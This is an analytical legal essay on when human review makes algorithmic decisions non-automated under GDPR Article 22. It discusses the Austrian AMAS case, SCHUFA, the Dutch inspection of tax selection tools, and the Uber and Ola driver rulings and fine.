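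On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day its use was due to become compulsory, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that the internal rules left the final decision to advisers, but considered them too weak a safeguard because they did not legally bind the service and nobody outside could review whether staff followed them. It could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the score alone. It also argued that the service had shortened its consultations, which made advisers more likely to routinely adopt the computer's result.

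The employment service appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, whereas AMAS only gave advisers information. The internal rules were binding on staff and clearly required the adviser to decide. The court also found that the service had instructed and trained advisers not to adopt the algorithm's result without question.

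The court's answer on the shorter consultations was less convincing. It said that whether the processing was lawful was separate from whether the service ensured that staff used it properly, and that it had to decide only the first question. But whether a decision is solely automated depends on how people make it.

### Instructions and training after SCHUFA

The data protection authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The court rejected part of the authority's argument, holding that the law on the employment service described the service's tasks and the permitted data clearly enough to justify processing the data in general. But it treated Article 22 as a separate question and set aside the lower court's decision on that point.

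Following SCHUFA, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that calculating a jobseeker's chances is itself an automated decision if the result decisively determines the person's group and the other conditions of Article 22 are met. This applies even if advisers have the final say, since the lender in SCHUFA had it too. Unlike in SCHUFA, the employment service both calculated the score and used it, but the court did not discuss this difference. It reasoned that a separation between the calculation and the later decision, which might be purely formal, was not enough to avoid Article 22. That reasoning would apply equally to a bank with its own scoring system.

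The court then said that the instructions and training might justify assuming that advisers did not assign people to groups exclusively on the basis of AMAS, but did not rule out that AMAS was decisive. An adviser can follow her training and question the score in every interview, yet still adopt it nearly every time because little else affects the result.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether the score determined the outcome in practice. The lower court had made no specific findings on which other factors advisers considered, how much these counted, or how advisers were supposed to use the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore sent the case back and required an oral hearing.

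In a footnote to its 2025 draft guidance, the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that the Federal Administrative Court had ruled that a controller must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. But the case number in the footnote belongs to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's 2023 judgment, which explains why training may not be enough. The Federal Administrative Court did make the point about training in 2020, but according to the later judgment, it was a finding about what the employment service had done. The footnote presents it as a general duty.

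### The outcome after the case went back

The Federal Administrative Court ruled in the employment service's favour again on 1 September 2025. This time it applied the SCHUFA test and concluded that AMAS would not be decisive. PPC Land quotes the court's finding that the advisers' involvement was substantive and that they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value in each case.

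The court's reasons correspond closely to the three criteria in the 2018 guidelines, although it was answering a different question:

- **Authority:** Advisers could correct the result, and the algorithm could not later overwrite the correction.
- **Competence:** Their training covered how to assess a person's prospects independently. They could see a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check results that seemed implausible.
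- **Information:** A personal interview always came first, and the training told advisers to look for factors that the algorithm missed. Its education scale, for instance, had only three levels, so an adviser had to ask about more specific qualifications.

The service also monitored how often advisers changed the result, so that it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the result. Each office had an ombudsman for complaints. The data protection authority had relied on expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite these rules and controls.

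This examination is much fuller than the one in 2020, and the monitoring would have addressed the risk that people ignore instructions. But the court was largely predicting how AMAS would work, since the system had been piloted from the end of 2018 and never became compulsory. The court's reasoning, as PPC Land reports it, relies on rules, training and controls, and includes no figures for how often advisers in the pilot departed from the score. If nobody has measured the score's influence, a lack of signs that it is decisive is weak evidence that it isn't.

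Training slides from the employment service, AMS (2020), state that its targets and performance indicators for that year used only the chances calculated by computer. AMS's instructions to advisers distinguish these from chances set by an adviser. Several indicators left out the low group. So if an adviser moved someone from the low group to the middle one and the person then found a job, the office's results on those indicators would apparently not have included that success.

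Designing the indicators this way was sensible because it stopped an office from improving its figures by relabelling difficult clients. But it also meant that a correction helped the jobseeker and not the office. This suggests that a court assessing a score's influence should look at how an organisation measures success as well as at its training materials. It does not show that advisers followed the score, and under the same instructions they were to focus on the client's opportunities rather than the percentage.

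According to VOL.AT, the service had to delete all its AMAS data in autumn 2020, before the ruling, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million, and its head said it would not revive the system. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

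### The debate over the Dutch reading

In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised the government that public bodies may, under certain conditions, use selection tools without a specific law if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. At a parliamentary debate in January 2025, the MP Ergin asked whether the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment was stricter than this advice.

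The state secretary for justice and security replied for the government on 6 March in a letter to parliament, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). He saw no sign that the authority's reading was less strict. He read SCHUFA as meaning that a decision is automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated value, even if a human makes it. He inferred that human intervention has to be meaningful, which was also the authority's position. The person intervening must be able to judge whether the selection is justified in the particular case, and must know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

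The inference is reasonable, but the Court of Justice did not make it, and did not address what a lender's employee should know or be able to judge. The letter starts with a test of the score's influence and ends with a test of the reviewer's understanding. The two tests give the same result only if reviewers who understand a score stop depending on it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had explained 15 months earlier why reviewers might still depend on a score they understand.

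In April, the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice in an article. She argued that the authority's conditions for selection tools were hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they did not determine whether a decision was based solely on profiling. An MP put her arguments to the government, and the exchange was published in July as *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025). The two state secretaries who answered partly agreed. They explained that the conditions did not match Article 22 because the authority had written them for situations outside it.

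They again denied any conflict with SCHUFA. In their view, a tool that only helps an official decide whether to ask questions or gather information falls outside the prohibition, provided that the consequences depend on meaningful human intervention. The distinction is fair when the later investigation can change the result, as when an official rejects a flagged claim because the claimant has no receipt. If the official rejects it mainly because the tool flagged it, the case looks much more like SCHUFA.

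The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to assess the German law, but it explained that any national law allowing exceptions to the prohibition must contain suitable safeguards and comply with the GDPR's general principles. The state secretaries also said that the Court had not ruled on such national laws, which is too broad.

Some of the other answers in Van Nispen and colleagues are more cautious than the March letter. The government acknowledged that what makes human intervention meaningful "is not yet definitively determined" (in translation). It also agreed that, without clear documentation of the role profiling played in a decision, it is practically impossible to establish whether the decision was based solely on profiling. The government's confidence that Dutch practice complies therefore depends on records that public bodies may not have.

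The best evidence for a looser Dutch reading is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft guidance on human intervention. The authority wrote that if a person only checks an algorithm's output, the decision has essentially been made already and the algorithm could be seen as having a decisive role, but that a thorough human analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. Under SCHUFA, a score that plays a decisive role is itself an automated decision, and the Court did not mention an exception for thorough analysis. The two positions are compatible if the analysis makes the algorithm less decisive. If the reviewer analyses every file thoroughly and the score still determines the outcome in nearly every case, the Dutch draft is more lenient than SCHUFA.

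### The reviewer's qualities or the score's weight

Under the 2018 guidelines, whether a human decision is really automated depends mainly on the reviewer's authority, competence and information, while under SCHUFA it depends on the score's actual weight in the outcome. If an employee confirms every result without reading the file, the decisions would count as automated under both tests. The tests can give different results for the officer who refused 194 of 200 applicants.

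Low reliance on a score is also not enough to show that a review is meaningful. Suppose Joris, the untrained reviewer from the earlier example, distrusts computers and reverses 80 of 200 refusals on a hunch. The score is hardly decisive, but he lacks the competence that the guidelines require, and applicants gain little if a guess replaces the calculation.

When a bank uses a score from an outside credit agency, both tests can apply because there are two decisions to assess. The agency's score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Whether the bank's own refusal is also solely automated can still depend on its loan officers. The tests conflict more directly when an organisation uses its own score. The Austrian courts combined them by asking whether the score was decisive and treating the advisers' powers and training as evidence. The supreme court has kept the focus on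 whether the score was decisive. In a June 2026 case on the right to an explanation, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) again referred to whether an automated result plays a decisive role in a later decision about a person.

The weight test is difficult to apply because officers can agree with a score without being influenced by it. If a bank's officers refuse 194 of 200 low-scoring applicants, the 97% refusal rate doesn't show how much the score influenced them. The bank could measure this by giving the same files to equally experienced officers who cannot see the scores. If those officers refuse 188 applicants, the difference is only six refusals. If they refuse 120, the difference is 74, which is strong evidence that the score changes what officers do.

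The first result may or may not help the bank in court. In SCHUFA, the Court described a lender as "drawing" on a score, which suggests influence, but it was satisfied with the finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals. A court could reasonably accept the experiment as proof that the officers reach their own conclusions. It could also decide that an applicant whose score is almost always followed by a refusal needs an explanation of that score, whatever the officers would have done without the score.

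The test based on the reviewer's qualities is easier to apply, because an inspector can check permissions, training records and screens before the system has affected anyone. The system's actual influence can be seen only in use or in a realistic trial. But the test based on qualities is also easier to satisfy on paper. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that current legal definitions fail to capture the variety of systems that assist human decision-makers. A loan officer with a good training record and a 97% refusal rate illustrates the problem.

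The SCHUFA judgment has greater legal force than the guidelines, but the Court did not say how its test applies to a careful reviewer or an in-house score, so a bank cannot safely rely on either test alone. It needs officers who meet the 2018 criteria and data on what those officers decide without seeing the score.

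## The Dutch inspection of tax selection tools

The Dutch tax administration uses more than 100 selection tools to decide which tax returns and applications its staff should check by hand. Since 2025 the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has been pressing the tax administration to show whether those checks amount to meaningful human intervention. In its inspection, the regulator applies all three reviewer criteria to a working organisation.

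The Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief "Verzoek tot het maken van een plan"* (2025), a letter from the state secretary to parliament, gives an example of what the tools do. People who deduct home financing costs for the first time often make mistakes. A tool can pick out their returns so that an official can correct any mistakes before the taxpayer receives a wrong assessment.

### The October 2024 advice

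The tax administration has more to lose than a bank if its reviewers don't count as human involvement, because it generally cannot rely on the contract or consent exceptions in Article 22. It therefore needs a law that permits its solely automated decisions. A general Dutch provision permits public bodies to make such decisions, but not when they are based on profiling. If selecting a tax return were itself a prohibited decision, the selection tools would need a specific law. In March 2024 the state's lawyer interpreted the prohibition broadly, and the government then asked the data protection authority for its view.

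The answer, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), was more favourable to the tax administration. The authority did interpret "decision" and "profiling" broadly. For example, a tool that labels 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk. But Article 22 applies only to serious effects, and in the authority's view ordinary checks, requests for more information and a higher chance that an official will discover a mistake do not normally have such effects.

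The authority concluded that public bodies may select files by risk without a specific law under five conditions:

- They have examined the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Serious effects follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection has no other serious effects automatically, for instance because software passes the result to other authorities.
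- The person concerned can find out about the selection.

The authority then applied this to income tax. Software checks every return against a set of selection rules. If no rule applies, it issues an assessment that follows the return. This is a solely automated decision with legal effect, but the authority did not consider it based on profiling, because the amount comes from the taxpayer's actual figures. If a rule does apply, an official checks the return by hand.

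The manual check addresses the main danger of profiling, that a general assumption may be wrong about a particular person. Many first-time homeowners make mistakes, but the official checks whether this one did. An official who reduces the deduction because the mortgage statement shows a lower amount is relying on the statement, not the profile. In SCHUFA, by contrast, a low score almost always decided the outcome.

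The authority added that the manual check does not take the decision outside Article 22 if the official does not know precisely how the selection rule works. It also said that public bodies cannot use a selection rule whose criteria, such as the weights in a neural network, nobody can properly examine, because people might then be unable to prove discrimination in court. The 2018 guidelines are much less firm about models that no person can read.

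### What the tax administration reported

The authority had not investigated any tools for its advice. It was already supervising the tax administration under a five-year arrangement that began in April 2024, according to an internal briefing note, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). In March 2025 it used that arrangement to request details of every selection tool. It published the results in an explanatory note, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which accompanied a letter dated 8 August.

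| Subject | What the tax administration reported |
|---|---|
| Human intervention | Present for over three quarters of the tools, absent for nearly 15%, unknown for the rest |
| Impact assessment | Completed for under 10%; for over 80%, none completed and none planned, or no information |
| Basis for the selection criteria | General experience for 40%, statistical analysis for under 10%, not recorded for nearly 15% |
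| Age | The oldest tool dates from 1994 or 1995; the starting year is unknown for over 15% |

For more than a quarter of the tools, the tax administration did not know or did not state how many selection rules they contained, so it would struggle to teach reviewers how those tools work.

The tools without human intervention may be lawful. A public body does not need a reviewer if the outcome has no serious effect, and Dutch law also allows some automated decisions that involve no profiling. The authority told the tax administration to examine the effects of each of these tools, and of each tool for which it did not know whether a human was involved.

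For the remaining tools, over three quarters of the total, the authority did not accept the reported human intervention as enough. A "yes" on a questionnaire could mean that an official compares a return with the taxpayer's documents, or that the official approves whatever correction the tool suggests. Only the first kind of review takes the decision outside Article 22. The GDPR also requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the tax administration had to assess whether the intervention was meaningful and, if necessary, investigate.

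It had few documents to do this with. If there were 102 tools, the number in the tax administration's later plan, at least 77 had reported human intervention and at most ten had an impact assessment. So for at least 67 tools, the tax administration reported that a human was involved but did not have the impact assessment that should record what that person did. Some tools had undergone other privacy checks, but these might cover only the model, not the whole process.

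### What reviewers of tax returns need

On page 11 of the note, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained what the tax administration should look for. Its explanation closely follows the three criteria from 2018:

- **Information:** The official has all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the taxpayer can add, and can take individual circumstances into account.
- **Competence:** The official has the information and training to determine, prevent or change the consequences, and understands in outline how the tool selects returns and how human judgement affects the final decision.
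- **Authority:** The official can go against the algorithm, does so when necessary, and is not too quick to accept its output as true.

The last point concerns what reviewers do as well as what they are allowed to do, so the tax administration would need to look at files, such as returns that a tool had flagged but later turned out to be correct.

The authority relaxed its position on competence. In October 2024 it wanted officials to know precisely how a selection rule worked, but ten months later it asked only for an understanding "in outline" (in translation). It did not explain the change. The later standard is more realistic, because some of the tools have more than 100 rules. An official who handles first-time homeowners' returns needs to know that the tool flagged a return because deductions in such returns often contain errors, and that this is weak evidence of an error by the particular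 taxpayer.

If a review falls short, the tax administration has to improve the officials' information, training or working process. If the selection involves profiling and there is still no meaningful human intervention before it has a serious effect, the selection needs a specific law.

### Harm that a reviewer cannot correct

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was mainly concerned about the selection criteria. In its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it expressed "serious concerns" (in translation) about whether the tax administration could show that its criteria were objectively justified. For more than half of the tools, the criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis.

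As with biased credit software, good reviewers cannot solve this problem by themselves, because they see one file at a time. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 taxpayers, and 10% of each group make a mistake. A tool sends officials 2,000 returns from the first group and 500 from the second, and 10% of the returns selected from each group contain a mistake. Officials who review these returns perfectly will correct 200 from the first group and 50 from the second, so people in the first group are four times as likely to have a mistake corrected.

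The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommended comparing the selected group with a random sample of returns, to see whether the tool selects some people too often. It also asked the tax administration to check whether selection in one year leads to selection in later years. It pointed to a 2023 case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in which software had selected a woman's return because an earlier return had been corrected and her deduction for health costs was high relative to her income. Rules like these could select chronically ill or disabled people year after year, even if each official treats them fairly.

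### The disputed definition

The tax administration delivered its plan, the *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), on 1 December 2025. The plan covers 102 tools and sets out how teams of legal, technical and tax specialists will test them. The tax administration gave four tools very high priority and nine high priority, based on factors such as the use of sensitive data, whether a human was involved and how many returns the tool affected. It aimed to test all 13 by the end of 2026, and 40 tools in total. It estimated that each test in the first phase would take 264 working days, spread over the whole team.

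The plan's glossary describes human intervention in two different ways. The entry for "automated decision-making" repeats the three criteria from the 2018 guidelines, taken from the state lawyer's advice. The entry for "meaningful human intervention" describes a person who can sufficiently judge whether the selection was justified in a particular case and knows how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

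In an annex to its assessment of 23 February 2026, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected to the second description. It wrote that the definition seemed to depend heavily on whether the official could judge the selection, whereas how the organisation arranges the intervention is essential. It then restated the requirements on information and competence from its August note, and wrote that officials must also be able to change the automated decision during a manual check.

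The objection was right, but the wording the authority criticised was almost entirely its own. The authority had written in its 2024 advice that the person who intervenes must be able to judge whether selection is justified in a particular case. The state secretary for justice had used the same test in his letter to parliament in March 2025. The tax administration introduced the definition with the words "according to the AP", the authority's initials. In its objection, the authority referred the tax administration to its July 2025 guidance and page 11 of its August note, but did not mention that it had changed its emphasis.

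The difference matters because a selection can be justified even when the return is correct. Suppose a taxpayer with a modest income deducts €9,000 in health costs, and a tool flags the return because the amount is unusually high. An official who asks only whether the selection was justified can answer yes without opening an invoice. To decide on the deduction, she needs the invoices, knowledge of which costs the law allows, and the authority to accept the full €9,000. The narrower definition mentions neither the invoices nor the authority to accept the deduction.

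The test teams have to decide whether each process includes meaningful intervention, so the choice of definition could affect the results for every tool. A team using the narrower definition might approve a process in which officials understand the tool well but cannot change the outcome. The authority said there should be no uncertainty about the term and put it on the agenda for its first progress meeting with the tax administration.

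### Progress in 2026

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was otherwise positive about the plan. In its letter, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), it called the plan a solid basis for improvement but said that success depended on how the tax administration carried it out. It warned that delay, including in changing the tools where necessary, could lead to heavier enforcement. It also asked for monthly reports and announced its own follow-up checks.

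The tax administration adopted its new testing framework in early 2026 and sent the first completed tests to the authority in July, according to the *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026), a progress update for a parliamentary debate on 3 September. The state secretary for tax wrote that the schedule was under pressure and that the tax administration was adding staff. Its targets for 2026 had not changed, and it aimed to finish testing all the tools by the end of 2027. The authority intended to check every test completed in 2026.

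None of the completed tests had led to a change in a tool. The first tools may have been sound, or the tests may have been too lenient. The update did not include the number of tests the tax administration had completed or their findings on human intervention. Fixing weak human review might also require changes to training or working procedures rather than the tool, so the absence of tool changes reveals little about the reviewers. The authority's follow-up checks should be better evidence if the authority examines how officials handle returns and does not just read the test reports.

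### What supervision can show that a fine cannot

This kind of supervision can cover a whole organisation, including tools that nobody has complained about, whereas a fine usually concerns a breach that a regulator has already established, often in a single process. The wider scope is valuable for selection tools because people often don't know that software picked out their file. The authority learned how often the tax administration lacked basic information about its tools only because it asked about every one.

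Through supervision, the authority can also check whether reviewers improve. If officials lack access to taxpayers' documents, the authority can ask for a change and check a few months later whether they now use them. It can also correct a misunderstanding early, as it did with the definition, before the tax administration tests 102 tools against the wrong standard. Other organisations can learn from a fine which practices were inadequate, but they may still not know what would be adequate.

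So far, however, the evidence about reviewers comes mainly from the tax administration's own answers. The authority noticed that departments differed in how they answered and how much detail they gave. It has not published figures on how long officials spend on a selected return, or how often they conclude that the tool flagged one wrongly. The inspection has therefore shown that the tax administration could not demonstrate meaningful review across its tools, but not that its officials merely follow them. The finance ministry similarly concluded in its briefing note that the available information was not enough to establish whether the tax administration complied with Article 22.

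The tax administration can keep using the tools while it tests them. Its plan also explicitly excludes repairing past decisions that relied on tools that fail the new tests. So a taxpayer who received a wrong assessment three years ago gets no remedy through the project, even if the tests reveal the cause.

The supervision also does not produce a binding interpretation of the law. The authority wrote the advice, commented on the plan and will judge the results, largely against its own standards. If it imposed a fine, the tax administration could challenge it, and a court would then have to decide whether those standards were correct. A court has no reason to decide this while the two sides cooperate.

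### The survey of other public bodies

There is much less evidence about other Dutch public bodies. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 86 members of a network of public service providers, received 36 complete responses, and held group interviews with eleven organisations. Based on the interviews, Article 22's prohibition did not appear to apply to the tools described. But the researchers had not examined how the organisations used the tools in practice, and some organisations were still working out which tools they had.

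Many of the organisations believed that a risk score determines which files staff look at first but does not affect how staff assess them. They may be right, but the experiments on risk scores and anchoring give reason to doubt it. An organisation that assumes a score cannot influence its staff has little reason to measure that influence or train staff to resist it.

The government drew a stronger conclusion from the survey than the evidence supports. In its letter to parliament of 12 June, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), the interior ministry acknowledged that the findings could not be generalised. Yet it also wrote that there was always meaningful human intervention between selection and any decision in the practice the researchers had examined. The interviews show only that the organisations say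 a member of staff always handles the file. Ten months before the letter, the data protection authority had refused to treat a similar answer from the tax administration as proof.

Drouen and colleagues also found that the organisations as a whole seemed to know too little about selection tools. The large organisations appeared to have enough specialists, although expertise on discrimination lagged behind. The interior ministry plans to help organisations share knowledge and use the more detailed standards that emerge from supervision of the tax administration.

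## Fines and court rulings on drivers, couriers and credit applicants

The Dutch data protection authority has been much tougher on Uber than on the tax administration. In August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million for letting software cut drivers off from its app. This is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority found no human involvement at all, so the fine gives little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be.

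In an older dispute with four of its drivers, Uber claimed that two specialised employees had reviewed each driver's case. Two Amsterdam courts reached different conclusions about that claim.

### Uber's risk team in court

Uber used software that applied dozens of rules to drivers' data to detect possible fraud. For example, it could flag a driver who repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time. Uber sent each of the four drivers a message saying it had deactivated their account for fraud. They could no longer earn money through the app, and Uber told them the decision was final.

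Uber said that people had made these decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a case summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber claimed that two members of its operational risk team examined the case after the software raised a flag, and that internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. According to De Clercq, another law firm, both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

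On paper, this process does well on all three criteria in the 2018 guidelines. Either employee could save the driver's account, the team specialised in fraud, and its members had to consider more than the flag. The two-person rule is also much better for the driver than requiring a manager's signature for every override, because any disagreement counts in the driver's favour.

How much the second employee adds depends on whether each employee reads the file and judges it independently. Suppose each recognises 30% of false alarms. If they judge independently, both will miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so together they will catch 51%. If the second employee copies the first, they will still catch only 30%. If both confirm every flag without reading the file, they will catch none.

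In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and held that there had been "meaningful human intervention". The dispute was mostly about whether the decisions were solely automated, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021), so the drivers lost on the main point.

Uber lost another case in the same court that year. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the court said Uber should reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver because it had removed them through solely automated decisions. Uber said it had only just learned of the case and that the court had given a default judgment in its absence. If so, the court had no description of a human review to assess, and its judgment doesn't show what reviewers need.

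### What Uber failed to prove

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had breached Article 22 in three of their cases. Uber again cited the risk team in its defence, but the court wanted more evidence of what the team had done.

The court began with the burden of proof, in passages quoted in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2024). The drivers had to argue, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were solely automated. But Uber had to support its denial in more detail than a defendant normally would, because it held most of the information about any human involvement.

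This rule is important because drivers cannot see how the company makes decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision. It is just as hard for a driver to prove that no human did. The Court of Appeal left that burden on the driver, but made it much less useful for the company to claim, without evidence, that a human made the decision.

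Zwenne also quotes a judgment against Facebook from three weeks earlier, in which the Amsterdam District Court held that the controller must prove that its processing is lawful. That case concerned the information Facebook gave its users. If courts applied this stricter rule to human review, a company without records of its reviewers' work could lose even if the driver had no evidence.

Uber's own documents weakened its defence. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that the court considered Uber's privacy statement, which said the company made automated decisions when it deactivated users identified as fraudulent. The court also noted that Uber's messages to drivers were very general and did not mention the specific conduct behind the decisions.

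A vague message is weak evidence by itself, because a company might investigate carefully and then say little to avoid helping fraudsters escape detection. Uber argued that revealing its anti-fraud methods would help people get around them. But it could have given the court a better description of the review than it had given the drivers.

The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, there were also no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a temporarily blocked driver and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

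Biber treats the team's location in Kraków, Poland, as part of the court's reasoning. The location should matter little, since an employee in Kraków can read a file as carefully as one in Amsterdam, though it would matter more if the distance explained why nobody spoke to the drivers.

Figures on how often the risk team cleared drivers flagged by the software could have helped Uber. If the team had cleared 150 of every 1,000, for example, the court would have had good reason to believe that the team influenced decisions. Notes in the four drivers' files would have been stronger evidence, because even a team that often clears drivers may not have looked properly at these four. A note might record that an employee checked the times of a driver's cancelled rides against a road closure and found no connection.

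The ruling makes the 2018 criteria harder to satisfy with a written procedure alone. A rule that two people must agree does not prove that they influenced the decision, and a specialised team may have the competence to question a flag without doing so. The court was most specific about information, since it considered whether Uber had heard from the drivers.

The Court of Appeal did not clearly introduce a duty to contact people before every decision. But a driver's explanation is especially relevant to an accusation of fraud. A record of five cancellations does not show whether the driver was cheating or had a sick child in the car, so a reviewer who never asks will often have to guess.

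In a response reported by TaxiPoint, a taxi trade publication, Uber maintained that the decisions were based on human review, as the lower court had accepted, and said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not obeyed the Court of Appeal's order to explain its decisions to two of the drivers. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, at €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Uber had supplied further information about the human review but none about the automated part of the decision. The penalty was therefore for failing to explain the software, and better reviewers would not have avoided it once the Court of Appeal had ruled.

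### The driver who had an interview

The remaining driver lost on Article 22. Uber had told this driver which behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview beforehand. The court considered this enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it shows that someone at the company dealt with the particular driver. It also gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. If a driver says that a passenger asked for a detour, the reviewer can check the route and the passenger's messages.

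But an interview does not prove that the other two criteria are met. An interviewer might believe the driver but have no power to keep the account open, like Marta with her comment box. Or the interviewer might be unable to judge the driver's explanation because nobody has taught them how the fraud rules work. A company could also hold a five-minute call after it has already decided, and its records would still show an interview. Courts should therefore ask what the interview could have changed.

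Because the court found that a human had intervened, this driver also had no right to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, explains that the court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. The drivers subject to decisions within Article 22 were entitled to learn, at an aggregate level, which factors had counted and how heavily. Uber could not rely on trade secrets to refuse all information.

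Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority took a broader view and granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch approach, a driver who had a short and unhelpful interview may be entitled to less information about the software than a driver whose file no human reviewed.

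It also makes courts' scrutiny of the reviewer more important. If a court accepts weak evidence of human involvement, the driver loses both the protection of Article 22 and information that might have shown how little the human contributed.

### Fraud scores and customer ratings

On the same day, the Court of Appeal ruled on other systems at Uber and at Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola calculated a fraud probability score for each driver and expressed it internally as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". According to Zwenne's summary, the court treated the score itself as the automated decision, rather than any decision Ola might later base on it.

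The court reasoned that the score determined whether Ola took further action. A negative score also implied a serious accusation and could lead to a report to the transport regulator and the loss of a taxi licence. Eight months later, the Court of Justice took a similar approach in SCHUFA.

The approach is open to criticism, because Ola's employees might have cleared many of the drivers the company flagged as suspicious. But a flag could still affect a driver, for example if Ola shared its suspicion before an employee had checked it. A company that wants its reviews to count as human involvement should therefore make sure a flag has no consequences until a reviewer has looked at the case.

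Uber said that passengers rated drivers and that it only averaged the ratings. The court nevertheless held that the average significantly affected drivers, at least indirectly, because Uber could use low ratings as a reason to deactivate an account.

Some decisions, such as matching a driver with a waiting passenger, happen too quickly for a person to review each one. Biber notes that the Court of Appeal also counted allocating rides and calculating prices as automated decisions. In a later collective claim against Uber, published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a foundation alleges that Uber allocates rides without human intervention and that no exception in Article 22 applies. If the court agrees, Uber will need a valid exception or a different system, since hiring better reviewers would not solve the problem.

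### The €824.99 million fine

The 2026 fine began with a 2020 complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had used software to track drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and had deactivated accounts automatically. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority, CNIL, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority considered all of these automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their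 accounts were blocked.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. PPC Land points out that the authority's summary of the decision does not divide the fine between the two breaches, so it is unclear how much of it is for leaving out a human. The authority said that Uber had since stopped the practices.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) instead describes Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did. Reuters, which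 had seen the decision and spoken to the company, is probably the better source for Uber's position.

In cases of suspected fraud, the two sides may largely agree that software blocked the account first and that an employee might look at it later. The legal question is whether the initial block is a decision with serious effects of its own. If software blocks a driver on Friday evening and an employee lifts the block on Monday morning, the driver loses a weekend's income even if the employee reviews the case well.

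Uber's best argument on this point is that the blocks were short. The Working Party listed a prolonged or permanent impact among the factors that make an effect significant, and a ten-minute block would hardly qualify. But even a few days without income can be serious for someone who lives on what they earn each week. The appeal court may therefore have to consider how long the blocks lasted and how much drivers depended on Uber.

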